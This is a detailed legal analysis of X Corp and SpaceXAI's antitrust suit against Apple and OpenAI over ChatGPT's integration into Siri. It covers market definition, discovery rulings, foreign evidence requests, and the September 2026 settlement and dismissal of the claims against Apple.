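The 80 per cent figure that JURIST reported when the suit began depends on whether chatbots have close substitutes. Courts consider how buyers respond to prices, along with practical signs such as whether the industry treats a product as a separate business and whether the product has special uses.

There is a decent case for a separate chatbot market. A chatbot can rewrite a letter in a friendlier tone, then shorten it, then translate it into Polish in one conversation, which an ordinary search engine can't do. Companies advertise chatbots as a distinct product, reviewers compare them with one another, and the main paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude (Anthropic's chatbot) and Gemini have all cost about $20 a month.

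The boundaries are much less clear in practice. Someone wondering when to prune roses can ask ChatGPT or type the question into Google, which now often puts an AI-written answer above the links. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024, so chatbots and search engines have become more alike. A programmer might use a specialised coding tool, and an office worker might use Microsoft's Copilot, which has run largely on OpenAI's models. It isn't obvious whether a request to Copilot should count towards Microsoft's share or OpenAI's.

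OpenAI ran something close to a test of this market in February 2026, when it began showing ads to some Americans who use ChatGPT for free. Most people would call that a small drop in quality. If hardly anyone left, ChatGPT probably has some market power, and if many did, where they went would help show which products belong in the market. OpenAI will have these figures, and economists for both sides will want them.

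Much can depend on how a court defines the market. In November 2025, five days after Judge Pittman let the Texas suit continue, another federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the US government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in social networking. The government had left TikTok and YouTube out of the market, but Boasberg found that people now used them in place of Facebook and Instagram. Once he included them, Meta no longer looked like a monopolist. He also said the government had to prove that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the trial, not just years earlier.

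X Corp and SpaceXAI are in a slightly better position on timing because they want damages as well as an order to change OpenAI's conduct. Damages depend on OpenAI's power when the alleged harm occurred. But if OpenAI has since lost that power, a court has little reason to order a change in its conduct.

### ChatGPT's share of use

The allegation of 80 per cent was reasonable in August 2025, at least by some measures. Similarweb, which estimates internet traffic, put ChatGPT at about 87 per cent of visits to the main chatbots' websites in January 2025 and about 65 per cent by January 2026. Over the same period, Gemini rose from about 6 per cent to more than 20. By January 2026, Grok had about 3 per cent and Claude about 2.

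ChatGPT was still growing during this time and had about 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Its share fell because the others, particularly Gemini, grew faster. Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US store that February.

Website visits leave out people who use a phone app, and they miss nearly all activity on Meta's assistant, which most people use inside WhatsApp, Instagram or Facebook. Meta said in May 2025 that its assistant had a billion monthly users. By that count it was at least as big as ChatGPT, though the count may include people who tapped the assistant once by accident. ChatGPT would be well ahead of Meta by time spent or money paid. These figures are also worldwide, while a US court may look only at Americans.

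ChatGPT's lead was large but shrinking. Gemini more than tripled its share in the first full year that ChatGPT was the only outside chatbot in Siri, which makes it harder for the plaintiffs to argue that the prompts from iPhones shut competitors out.

Gemini's rise also helps the plaintiffs a little. Google makes Android and the most popular search engine and web browser, and it has put Gemini into all three. So the competitor that gained most on ChatGPT didn't need Apple's help to reach people. SpaceXAI can say that Grok, which has X but no phone or browser, is the kind of competitor that suffers when it can't get distribution through Apple. This is a fair argument that distribution matters, but it doesn't show that OpenAI blocked competitors from getting it.

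### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit on the same day as Apple. It argued that material in X Corp and xAI's own complaint contradicted their allegation of an exclusive agreement, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025). This can be a strong argument even at an early stage, because a judge doesn't have to accept a description of a document that the document disproves.

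Still, the defence has the same weakness for OpenAI as for Apple, because the deal could have been exclusive in practice. Internal emails about what OpenAI offered Apple and asked for in return could therefore matter more than the wording of the contract.

OpenAI also said that iPhone owners could freely use every competing chatbot. This is true, and it is probably OpenAI's best argument for a jury, since many jurors will have installed an app. Its legal force depends on how many iPhone owners never install a competing chatbot. Judge Mehta found in the search case that defaults are powerful because most people keep them, even when switching takes a few seconds. But ChatGPT isn't quite a default on the iPhone, because the owner has to turn it on. People who do so may also be the most willing to download another chatbot.

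OpenAI's third defence, MLex reports, was that the plaintiffs had no right to sue because any harm from adding ChatGPT to "certain features on certain iPhones" was speculative. To answer it, X Corp and SpaceXAI have to describe what would have happened without the deal. Apple might have put Grok into Siri beside ChatGPT, but it might also have chosen Gemini or waited until its own technology was good enough. In most of these scenarios Grok gains little or nothing. X Corp's position is weaker still, because it runs a social network and doesn't make a chatbot. It can claim a loss if people use X partly for Grok, but that loss would be less directly connected to the deal.

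All of these arguments are unresolved. When Judge Pittman denied the motion, he said he was not judging the merits and would consider disputes of fact later in the case, according to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*.

### The charge of harassment

OpenAI has said from the start that the case is really about Musk. On the day the suit was filed, OpenAI called it part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment", according to PBS's *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI alleging they are stifling AI competition*. Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI Blasts X's Suit Over Apple Deal As 'Lawfare' Campaign*, reported that OpenAI's lawyers, in a motion to dismiss, accused Musk of using the courts to fight the company on several fronts. They wrote that Musk was "plowing billions into his AI competitor" and wanted to give a business grievance "a legal patina".

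OpenAI repeated the charge in later filings. Two days after the motion to dismiss, OpenAI (2025) answered a separate xAI trade-secrets suit in California, calling it "a new chapter, with new meritless theories". In December, while opposing a demand for documents in Texas, it described the Apple suit as "just one in a series" meant to give xAI an edge, according to MLex's *OpenAI opposes X Corp.'s motion to compel in US antitrust litigation* (2025).

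There is some evidence for this view. On 10 June 2024, hours after Apple announced the integration, Musk posted that he would ban Apple devices from his companies if Apple built OpenAI's software into its operating system. He called the plan "an unacceptable security violation". His complaint then was that Apple would be careless with people's data. The antitrust argument came in public fourteen months later, when he was unhappy with Grok's place in the App Store. Somebody who thinks that sending iPhone prompts to a chatbot company is a security risk should not also want Apple to send them to Grok. (Musk might say that he trusts his own company and not OpenAI.)

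None of this is much of a legal defence. US law penalises sham lawsuits, but only those so weak that no reasonable plaintiff could expect to win, and a judge who thought this suit was that weak would be unlikely to have let it continue. The charge could still help OpenAI by giving a jury a simple story about a founder who fell out with his old company, and by giving the judge a reason to limit how much of OpenAI's confidential information Musk's side can see.

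### What the plaintiffs must prove

For the Section 1 claim, the agreement is easy to prove because both companies announced it. It is harder to show that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably by closing off enough of a properly defined market. The appeals court in the Microsoft case said an exclusive deal usually has to cover roughly 40 or 50 per cent of a market to violate Section 1.

Whether the ChatGPT deal comes close to that depends on which ways of reaching a chatbot the jury counts. If it counts all of them, including websites and apps, Siri is probably a minor one and the claim should fail. If it counts only assistants built into phones, the iPhone's 65 per cent share of US smartphones looks much more serious. Even then, many of those iPhones were too old for the ChatGPT option when the suit began, and Grok was free to seek a place on Android phones. The plaintiffs must also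 show that the contract is exclusive in practice. If they prove all this, OpenAI can still show that the deal had benefits, such as giving iPhone owners a better assistant at no charge.

For attempted monopolisation, the Supreme Court set out the test in *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993). A plaintiff has to prove three things:

- **Anticompetitive conduct.** OpenAI must have done something that shuts competitors out for reasons other than having a better product. This again comes down to the Apple contract.
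- **Specific intent to monopolise.** OpenAI must have meant to control prices or destroy competition. Wanting to beat Grok, or to be the biggest chatbot company in the world, is not enough.
- **A dangerous probability of success.** OpenAI must have been close to getting monopoly power in a real market, which the plaintiffs have to define.

Market share matters most for the last of these, attempted monopolisation. The federal appeals court that covers Texas normally requires at least half of a market for actual monopolisation, and somewhat less for an attempt. ChatGPT would meet either threshold with 80 per cent of the market or with 65. But a court also considers whether a firm's share is rising or falling, and losing a quarter of it in a year suggests that the firm is either not trying to monopolise the market or not succeeding.

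Intent may be harder to prove. Lawyers usually look for an email saying that a deal is meant to keep a competitor out. In a late 2024 strategy paper that became public through the Google search case, OpenAI argued that people should be able to choose their own AI assistant on any phone. OpenAI wanted them to choose ChatGPT, but the paper doesn't read like a plan to keep competitors out of Siri.

For the conspiracy claim, courts in Texas require a specific intent to monopolise, an agreement to create the monopoly, an act that carries out the agreement, and an effect on a substantial amount of interstate trade. Unlike the attempted monopolisation claim, the conspiracy claim doesn't require the plan to come close to success. The signed contract could serve as the act, and the sums involved are plainly large enough to meet the trade requirement.

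The shared intent is hard to prove because Apple had little reason to want OpenAI to become a monopolist. Phone makers do better when several suppliers compete for a place on the phone. If ChatGPT became the only chatbot worth having, OpenAI could demand more money from Apple or take its best features to Samsung. X Corp and xAI answered that the deal gave both companies something they wanted, by protecting Apple's iPhone from super apps and OpenAI's ChatGPT from Grok. Such a bargain would make sense, but the plaintiffs have to prove that the two companies meant to make it. Evidence that both companies benefited from the deal won't be enough, since both sides benefit from almost every contract.

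## What did the court decide before Apple left the case?

By the time Apple left the case, no judge had ruled on whether the ChatGPT deal was legal. Judge Pittman had decided that the case would stay in Fort Worth and that all the claims could go ahead. Most later rulings were about evidence, and many came from Hal Ray, a magistrate judge (a judge who handles pretrial disputes referred by the main judge).

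### Why the case stayed in Fort Worth

X Corp and xAI sued in Fort Worth, although they could have sued in northern California, where Apple and OpenAI have their headquarters. X's own headquarters is in Bastrop, near Austin, which is in a different federal district from Fort Worth. The location affects who sits on the jury, which appeals court's precedents apply and how soon a trial starts. X Corp and xAI stressed the timing of the trial when they asked to keep the case in Fort Worth, according to Law360.

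On 1 October 2025, the day after Apple and OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit, Judge Pittman on his own initiative ordered both sides to explain quickly what the case had to do with Fort Worth. The order concerned venue, the choice among courts that may all have the power to hear a case, although Mealey's *Judge Wants Jurisdiction Briefing In Apple-ChatGPT Integration Antitrust Suit* (2025) described it as a question of jurisdiction. Pittman gave the defendants until 9 October to request a transfer.

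Neither company moved to transfer the case out of Fort Worth, although OpenAI argued that it belonged in northern California. Apple said the case had no factual link to Fort Worth but conceded that a transfer would be inappropriate at that stage. Judge Pittman called Apple's objection tepid.

On 16 October, the judge reluctantly kept the case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, though he found "at best minimal connections" to Fort Worth. Perhaps the plaintiffs' best point was that Apple sells iPhones there and OpenAI offers ChatGPT nationwide, but he noted that this would make every federal court in the country a suitable venue. He also repeated a line from one of his earlier opinions, "[v]enue is not a continental breakfast", meaning that plaintiffs can't simply pick the court they like.

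That earlier opinion explains why he didn't act on his doubts. In 2024 he twice tried to send a lawsuit about credit card late fees from Fort Worth to Washington, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, stopped him both times. He wrote in October 2025 that its precedents had raised the standard for a transfer "to new heights" and left him no other option. The defendants hadn't asked for a transfer, so an order moving the case would have been easy to attack on appeal.

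Pittman then encouraged all the companies to move their headquarters to Fort Worth, praised the city's economic growth at some length, and linked to its business services page.

On the same day he set a fast schedule. The trial would fall within a four-week period starting on 19 October 2026, and all discovery, including the questioning of expert witnesses, had to end by 22 May, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). That allowed about fourteen months from complaint to trial, compared with almost three years in the US government's search case against Google. The plaintiffs got the speed they wanted, but the short schedule also gave them less time to find evidence.

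### The order letting the claims go ahead

On 13 November 2025, Pittman denied both motions to dismiss in an order that was extremely short for a case of this size. According to the text quoted by 9to5Mac, he ruled after what he called a thorough review, said he preferred summary judgment, and warned against reading the order as a judgment "(or pre-judgment)" on the merits. Bloomberg Law reported that he also told both sides to file further arguments.

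Pittman didn't discuss any of Apple's or OpenAI's arguments. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* summarised the allegation he allowed to proceed as a "system-level tie" between Siri's chatbot features and ChatGPT. In a tie, a company sells one product only to customers who also take another, as when it sells a printer only to people who agree to buy its ink. The term doesn't fit well here, because an iPhone owner can leave ChatGPT switched off and pays nothing extra for it. Pittman would probably have had to address that problem in a longer opinion.

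A judge has good reasons to say more at this stage. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court warned that antitrust discovery can be enormously expensive, so judges should check that a complaint is plausible before allowing discovery. Judges who check each claim separately often dismiss the weaker ones. If Pittman had dismissed the smartphone claim in November, the two sides would have had much less to argue about over the following months.

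On the other hand, it is hard to decide whether a contract is exclusive in practice without seeing the contract and the related emails. Pittman's preference for summary judgment makes sense for that question, but less so for whether a company that doesn't make phones can sue over a smartphone monopoly, which is largely a question of law.

The order was a victory for X Corp and xAI because it gave them access to Apple's and OpenAI's files. In it, Pittman didn't say which of their arguments, if any, he found convincing. Apple and OpenAI normally couldn't appeal until the end of the case, so they had to answer the complaint. The court gave them until 11 December, according to 9to5Mac.

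### OpenAI's source code

Under the federal rules, a party can demand evidence that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, meaning that the likely benefit justifies the cost and intrusion. A company that objects has to show why it shouldn't hand the material over.

On 5 January 2026, X Corp and xAI asked for OpenAI's source code. They said they needed it to answer any claim that Grok couldn't have worked inside the iPhone, and to find out whether Apple could have offered several chatbots at once. OpenAI had argued that technical obstacles made it impossible to integrate Grok, according to 9to5Mac's *Judge denies Musk’s bid to force OpenAI to hand over source code*.

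OpenAI replied that the code was irrelevant to the case. It had already handed over technical descriptions of the programming interfaces that Apple's software uses to send requests to ChatGPT and receive answers. It also offered two compromises. Both sides could agree not to use secret source code as evidence, or they could agree not to argue, based on source code, that Grok was technically unworkable. The plaintiffs refused both.

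Ray turned down the request on 22 January. In his order for the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, he found that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully kept Grok out. He said that even if it had been relevant, the plaintiffs should first have tried less intrusive ways to get the information. He remarked that the code "certainly would be of great interest to Plaintiffs", who compete with OpenAI.

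This looks like the right decision. Whether Siri could pass questions to Grok depended on Apple's software and on Grok, so the plaintiffs didn't need OpenAI's source code to find out. They may have worried that OpenAI's second offer left room for other technical excuses, since it covered only those connected with source code. But they could have tried to negotiate a broader promise, and rejecting the offer made it easier for Ray to suspect that they mainly wanted to see a competitor's secrets.

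He was also losing patience, and noted that the court's list of filings and orders in the case already had more than 135 entries after less than five months.

At the January hearing, the plaintiffs also asked for the files of Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and left for Anthropic in 2024. They said he had probably sent or received relevant documents. OpenAI answered that he had worked on something else. The court agreed with OpenAI and ruled that his documents were at most minimally relevant because he was not involved with Apple and because of when he left, as 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI* reports.

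### Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails

In February, OpenAI filed a motion accusing xAI of destroying messages. It said the plaintiffs had produced no emails, texts, Signal messages or messages from XChat, X's messaging service. The court hadn't yet ruled when 9to5Mac reported the accusation that month. If a judge finds that a company deliberately deleted messages to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell jurors to assume the messages were unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it.

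OpenAI filed another motion on 3 April. When Ray heard it on 13 May, the main remaining dispute was over Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX. OpenAI wanted the plaintiffs to search those accounts and his chat accounts for messages about the case.

X Corp and xAI said they had no control over those email accounts because they didn't represent Tesla or SpaceX. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk ran all the companies and clearly used the accounts for all of them. They gave the example of xAI's finance chief, who had written to Musk's SpaceX address about xAI business.

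Ray ordered the plaintiffs to produce the relevant messages by 3 June. He reasoned that a company controls an account if its executive uses it for company work, regardless of whose name is on the address. A California court had reached a similar conclusion about the same accounts in July 2025, in Musk's separate suit against OpenAI. At the hearing, the plaintiffs said they were still producing Musk's texts and XChat messages, more than three months after OpenAI had complained of receiving none. Ray gave them the same deadline for those.

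The plaintiffs took the dispute to Judge Pittman. They wrote that Musk "is not a plaintiff in this action", as quoted in MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026). They said OpenAI should get the emails from Tesla and SpaceX through the subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) it had already served on both companies.

This argument was stronger for Tesla than for SpaceX. Tesla is a separate listed company with its own shareholders and lawyers, and it could reasonably want a say in who searches its email. SpaceX had owned both plaintiffs since February, so treating it as unconnected to the case was hard to justify.

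Pittman rejected the objection on Tuesday 2 June, according to AppleInsider's *Elon Musk's SpaceX, Tesla email accounts must be handed over*. A district judge normally overturns this kind of magistrate's ruling only if it is clearly wrong, so the objection was unlikely to succeed. 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* reports that Pittman found the finance chief's emails to the SpaceX address enough "to compel discovery here". He also refused to pause the order. He set no new deadline, so Ray's deadline of 3 June, the next day, apparently still applied.

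The ruling to open the accounts gave OpenAI a way to look for statements about why Grok trailed ChatGPT. An email in which Musk blamed the model's quality or a late launch would hurt the plaintiffs badly, while one in which he blamed the lack of iPhone users would help them if he wrote it before anyone was planning a lawsuit. The ruling doesn't show whether Musk wrote either kind of email.

### What Apple had to hand over

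At the same May hearing, Ray considered several demands that X Corp and xAI had made of Apple. The companies had dropped their demand for an unredacted copy of Apple's recent agreement with Google to use Gemini in a new version of Siri. Ray ruled on the other demands in his written order for the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas.

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Why, or what it covered | Did they get it? |
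|---|---|---|
| Documents about how the Google agreement came about | OpenAI relied on the agreement in its defence | Only those that refer to possible exclusivity |
| Another Apple employee's files on smartphone competition | Apple's smartphone plans, iPhone sales and market share | No |
| The files of Craig Federighi and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive | Both allegedly made strategic decisions about the ChatGPT deal | Federighi's, but not Cook's |
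| Apple's weekly integration reports for a longer period | The court had extended discovery | Yes, until 31 July |
| All documents about Apple's rules on employees' use of chatbots | Apple had praised ChatGPT's safety while limiting its own staff's use of it | Only the rules themselves |

The first item was probably the most useful to the plaintiffs. Until then they had only been able to infer exclusivity, but now Apple had to search for documents that dealt with it directly. A document showing that Apple told Google in 2025 it couldn't add Gemini because of a promise to OpenAI would be close to the proof they needed. But if nobody at Apple had ever mentioned such an obstacle, Apple and OpenAI could use that as evidence that there wasn't one. Apple had until 17 June to produce the documents.

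The refusal of the smartphone documents was just as important. Ray described the suit as "an antitrust case relating to Apple's integration of OpenAI's software into Apple Intelligence" and thought that files about competition among phone makers were far outside its scope.

That description is oddly narrow, because it treats documents about market share as irrelevant even though Pittman had let the smartphone monopoly claim stand. The ruling didn't end the claim, because the plaintiffs could buy sales estimates from research firms and might already have had other Apple files. But sales estimates can't show that Apple's managers feared super apps, and the plaintiffs needed evidence like that to make their theory convincing.

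Like other courts, Ray was wary of demands aimed at the head of a large company, who knows a little about everything and can easily become a target for pressure. He found that Federighi, as head of software, had probably helped make the key decisions, and that nobody had explained what Cook's files would add. Apple had also asked the court in April to stop X Corp from questioning Cook and another senior executive under oath, according to *Apple Fights X's Bid To Depose Cook Over OpenAI Deal* (Jarvis, 2026). Ray's decision was about searching files, so it didn't settle that request.

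The argument about employees' use of chatbots was weak, because a company can think ChatGPT is the safest chatbot available and still not want its engineers to paste secret plans into it. Ray made much the same point.

### Requests to companies abroad

The plaintiffs also looked for evidence in Asia to show that Apple's rules had held back super apps. The companies that run the best-known super apps are outside the United States, where an American court can't simply order them to hand over documents.

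They used the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which a court in one country asks the authorities in another to collect evidence. The process has several steps:

1. A party asks its own court to approve a letter of request that describes the evidence.
2. The letter goes to the office that handles such requests in the other country.
3. That office checks whether the request meets the treaty's terms and its own country's conditions.
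4. If it does, a local court or official obtains the evidence under local law and sends it back.

The Texas court approved many such letters, but authorities in the receiving countries still had to decide whether to act on them. The treaty also lets countries refuse American-style pretrial requests for documents, and many have said they will.

South Korea was the first to refuse, objecting that X Corp and xAI had asked for far too much. The request concerned Kakao, whose messaging app now includes services such as payments and taxis. *Korea rejects Elon Musk's motion in dispute against Apple* (Milan, 2026) reported the refusal on 15 January.

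Singapore then refused four requests, for documents from Gojek, Grab, GrabTaxi and WeChat. The news came out around 1 June, when MacTech's *Singapore says nope to xAI’s requests for documents from local companies* (2026) picked it up. The headline of 9to5Mac's *Singapore court denies xAI’s requests for documents in lawsuit* attributes the decision to a court, but the letter came from the Attorney-General's Chambers, the government's legal office. It gave three reasons:

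- **The type of case.** The treaty covers civil and commercial matters, and the office considered antitrust and unfair competition claims to fall outside it.
- **The names.** The requests weren't specific enough about whom to examine, and the names given for Gojek and Grab didn't match any company in Singapore's business register.
- **The breadth.** The plaintiffs had asked for whole categories of documents, on subjects from revenue and in-app payments to App Store rankings and customers' switching habits. The office called this a "fishing expedition", meaning a search for evidence by someone who doesn't know what is there.

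The first reason is debatable, since this is a dispute between private companies over money. The second is embarrassing, but a corrected letter would easily fix it. The third is the most serious, because the plaintiffs would have to know which documents they wanted, and they had turned to these companies partly to find that out.

Requests to China, Indonesia, Japan, India and Vietnam were still pending then. Even a successful request might not have helped much, because the files could as easily have shown that Apple's rules were an inconvenience the super apps had coped with.

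### Depositions and a later trial

By spring 2026 the two sides were also arguing about depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. Federal rules normally allow each side ten. X Corp and xAI had obtained permission for more, and Apple and OpenAI wanted the same.

On 26 May, Apple and OpenAI complained that X wouldn't schedule the required number of depositions (Brewer, 2026, *Apple, OpenAI Say X Is Refusing To Allow Some Depositions*). Three days later, X called their request "simply opportunism at its most brazen" (Brewer, 2026, *X Corp. Calls Apple, OpenAI Deposition Bid 'Opportunism'*). The same day, a judge wrote that what was sauce for the goose was sauce for the gander (Eslinger, 2026, *'Sauce For The Goose'*) and ordered X to offer 20 employees for extra depositions.

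All this delayed the case. An amended order moved the end of discovery from 22 May to 31 July, and the trial moved from October 2026 to March 2027. Under the original schedule, Apple would have left the case five weeks before a trial could begin.

### How strong did each side look?

X Corp and xAI won the two decisions that let their suit continue, neither of which depended on evidence. They did much worse when they had to explain what evidence they needed and why: they failed to get OpenAI's code, Leike's files, Cook's files and the smartphone documents, and two foreign governments refused their requests.

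The plaintiffs obtained Federighi's files and the documents on exclusivity, which were worth more to them than most of what they didn't get. But Ray and officials in two other countries all found their requests too broad. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so losing these disputes doesn't prove that the plaintiffs' claims were weak. Still, the broad requests are roughly what one would expect from companies that had a theory about Apple's motives and were still looking for facts to support it.

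The refusals from Ray, South Korea and Singapore hurt the smartphone and super app claims most, because each one cut off evidence for them. The claim about the ChatGPT deal fared better; Ray treated it as central to the case and ordered Apple to search for the documents most likely to prove or disprove it.

OpenAI won most of its disputes, which protected its secrets and gave it access to Musk's messages but didn't establish any of its defences. No judge had yet decided whether the contract was exclusive in practice, whether chatbots are a separate market, or whether the deal harmed Grok. The claims against Apple were still pending when the plaintiffs dropped them.

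## What did the September filing do, and what has the court ruled since?

On Monday 14 September 2026, X Corp and SpaceXAI asked Judge Pittman to dismiss their claims against Apple, and he did so the same day. OpenAI then tried to find out what they had agreed with Apple, but by Thursday it had failed.

### The motion

X Corp and SpaceXAI said in their motion that they "have resolved their claims in this Action against Defendant Apple Inc.," Katz reported. They asked for a dismissal with prejudice, which Apple didn't oppose. Pittman's order left the claims against OpenAI in place.

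"Resolved" is vaguer than "settled" and could describe a payment, a business deal, or a plaintiff giving up. Reuters reported in Claims Journal that the filing gave no reasons and didn't indicate whether there was a settlement. None of the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions.

That uncertainty lasted about a day. On Tuesday OpenAI asked the court for the details of a settlement that, Law360 reported, SpaceXAI had signed that week. By the end of the week, the court had ruled on access to what Law360 called a "confidential settlement". The early reports described the motion accurately, but anyone who read only them could easily have thought Musk's companies had dropped Apple without an agreement.

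Apple has been more open in other cases about whether it had settled. When Apple and Firstface ended a patent suit in March 2024, they told the court that they had "settled their respective claims", according to their *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal* (2024). They didn't include the terms in that filing either. Companies often keep settlement terms private, but they have less reason to hide that they settled.

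The settlement doesn't show that Apple gave up much, because even a plaintiff who gets nothing has a reason to sign one. When a plaintiff drops its claims with prejudice, the Fifth Circuit treats the defendant as the winner for the purpose of court costs. Apple could therefore have asked X Corp and SpaceXAI to pay for items such as deposition transcripts, though each side normally pays its own lawyers, who cost far more. Parties usually agree on who pays these court costs as part of a settlement.

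### Why the plaintiffs needed the judge's permission

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff drop a case freely only near the beginning. Otherwise, a plaintiff could sue, see that the case was going badly, drop it, and start again in front of a different judge, and the defendant would have to pay for much of the same work twice.

| How a plaintiff can drop its claims | When it can do this | Who has to agree | Could X Corp and SpaceXAI have used it? |
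|---|---|---|---|
| File a notice | Before the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment | Nobody | Almost certainly not, as Apple's answer was due in December 2025 |
| File a signed agreement, called a stipulation | At any time | Every party that has appeared in the case | Only if OpenAI signed too |
| File a motion | At any time | The judge | Yes, and they did |

Apple and Firstface used a stipulation, which was easy because they were the only two parties. In the Texas case, a stipulation would also have needed the signature of OpenAI, which had appeared as a defendant and could have refused to sign until it saw the settlement. X Corp and SpaceXAI instead filed a motion, which needed only Pittman's approval.

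Rule 41 refers to dismissing "an action", which usually means a whole lawsuit, so it's debatable whether a plaintiff can use it to drop a single defendant. Some courts read the phrase literally and use a different rule to remove one party. The Fifth Circuit has allowed plaintiffs to drop a single defendant under Rule 41 since *Plains Growers v. Ickes-Braun Glasshouses* (1973), so the wording wasn't an obstacle in Fort Worth.

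In *Elbaor v. Tripath Imaging* (2002), the Fifth Circuit appeals court said that judges should normally grant a motion like this unless it would cause another party "plain legal prejudice", beyond the prospect of being sued again. "Prejudice" here means harm, unlike in the phrase "dismissal with prejudice". A defendant suffers such harm if, for example, a plaintiff that sued too late wants to drop the case and refile in a state with a longer deadline.

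Apple had no such complaint, because it wanted to leave the case and the plaintiffs were giving up the right to sue it again. OpenAI was losing a wealthy co-defendant with a strong interest in defending the ChatGPT deal, but courts don't usually count that as legal prejudice. Pittman's quick decision was therefore routine and doesn't suggest that he had views about the settlement or the claims.

### What "with prejudice" prevents

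When a judge grants a plaintiff's motion to drop claims under Rule 41, the plaintiff can sue on them again unless the order says otherwise. X Corp and SpaceXAI asked for an order barring them from suing Apple again on the same claims. For most purposes, the law now treats those claims as if the companies had lost them at trial.

Because they dropped their claims with prejudice, X Corp and SpaceXAI also can't sue Apple again for the same things under another law. The Fifth Circuit asks whether two lawsuits arise from the same basic facts, regardless of the legal claims they make. The companies couldn't, for example, take their complaints about Siri and the App Store to a Californian court as unfair competition claims.

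But they can still sue Apple over things it does in future. The Supreme Court considered a very similar situation in *Lawlor v. National Screen Service* (1955). A business that rented posters to cinemas had brought an antitrust suit in 1942 against the company that supplied them, then settled and had its claims dismissed with prejudice. In 1949 it sued again, alleging among other things that the supplier had since deliberately delivered slowly. The court allowed the second suit because the first dismissal couldn't have ended claims that didn't exist yet.

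If Apple signed a new contract in 2028 that banned Grok from Siri, the dismissal alone wouldn't stop SpaceXAI from suing over it. It is less clear whether the dismissal bars claims over what Apple did between August 2025, when the suit began, and September 2026. Companies that settle usually address such gaps in a release, a promise not to sue over listed matters, which can cover more than the dismissal does. But courts are reluctant to enforce a promise never to sue over future antitrust violations.

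The dismissal also binds only the plaintiffs and companies closely tied to them. The US government can continue its own antitrust case against Apple, and another chatbot company could still sue over the ChatGPT integration. The dismissal doesn't protect OpenAI, because a plaintiff can release one alleged conspirator and keep suing the other.

It also didn't decide whether Apple broke the law. Pittman made no findings about the contract, the App Store or the smartphone market, so Apple can't claim that a court cleared it, and nobody can treat the settlement as an admission of wrongdoing. In *Lawlor*, the first suit had also ended without findings of fact, so the Supreme Court held that it hadn't settled any of the disputed questions for later cases.

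If Apple and Musk's companies later disagree about the settlement, they may have to take the dispute to a court other than Pittman's. The Supreme Court held in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994) that a federal judge who dismisses a case has no automatic power to enforce the agreement that ended it, unless the dismissal order keeps that power or includes the agreement. Otherwise, a breach of the settlement is an ordinary contract dispute, often for a state court. Some secret settlements have become public through such lawsuits, because it is hard to sue over a contract without revealing some of it.

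### OpenAI's attempt to see the settlement

Katz reported on the Monday afternoon that OpenAI was already seeking access to the agreement, and on Tuesday 15 September OpenAI filed an emergency motion. It argued that the terms might undermine SpaceXAI's remaining allegations against it, according to Law360.

An emergency motion asks the judge to skip the usual timetable. In the Northern District of Texas, the other side normally has 21 days to respond to a contested motion, and the party that filed it then has 14 more to reply. On that schedule, OpenAI would have had to wait until late October for briefing to finish. OpenAI also couldn't just send the plaintiffs another document request, because discovery had been due to end on 31 July, six weeks before the settlement.

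To get the secret document, OpenAI had to explain why it was relevant, but it couldn't be specific about terms it had never read. That is presumably why it argued only that the terms *may* undermine the case.

Courts can get around this with in camera review, in which the judge reads the document in private. The judge ordered Apple and Musk's companies to give him a copy, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. News of the order was out by 16 September.

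Law360 reported that the court read the agreement and refused OpenAI's request because it found that the settlement wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI. DoNews' *美法官驳回OpenAI动议，苹果无需公开与SpaceXAI和解协议* (2026), a short item in Chinese written by software, dates the refusal to 17 September and names Pittman as the judge. It also reports that he found nothing of substance in the agreement that bore on the remaining dispute. The item wrongly describes the case as OpenAI's suit against SpaceXAI, but its date is probably right, since other outlets were reporting the refusal by the next day.

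Two days is fast for this case. The request for OpenAI's source code took 17 days, including three before Pittman passed it to Magistrate Judge Ray, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. The settlement required much less work because it involved one document that the judge could read himself.

### How a judge decides whether a settlement is relevant

The basic test, which Ray used for the source code, starts with relevance. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely to be true.

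Applying this test to a settlement is odd because a settlement isn't part of the events the lawsuit is about. Apple and SpaceXAI signed theirs about a year after the complaint, so it can't have caused the harm the complaint describes, but it could still contain something relevant to those events.

A bakery that receives spoiled flour might sue both the mill that ground it and the haulier that delivered it, then settle with the mill. The haulier would badly need to see the settlement if it included a statement that the flour was already damp when it left the mill. A settlement that only set out how much the mill would pay and when would reveal very little about whether the haulier left the cover off the lorry.

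The second kind of settlement can sometimes be useful to the remaining defendant. The amount might matter later if the haulier loses and wants credit for what the mill has already paid. If the mill has promised to help the bakery, the haulier can fairly ask the jury to be a bit sceptical of the mill's witnesses.

Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars both sides from using a settlement to prove or disprove a disputed claim, partly because people settle for many reasons and partly because they would settle less often if settlements could be used against them. A lawyer can still use a settlement for other purposes, such as showing that a witness is biased. The rule governs evidence at trial, so a party can sometimes get a document in discovery that it can't show to a jury.

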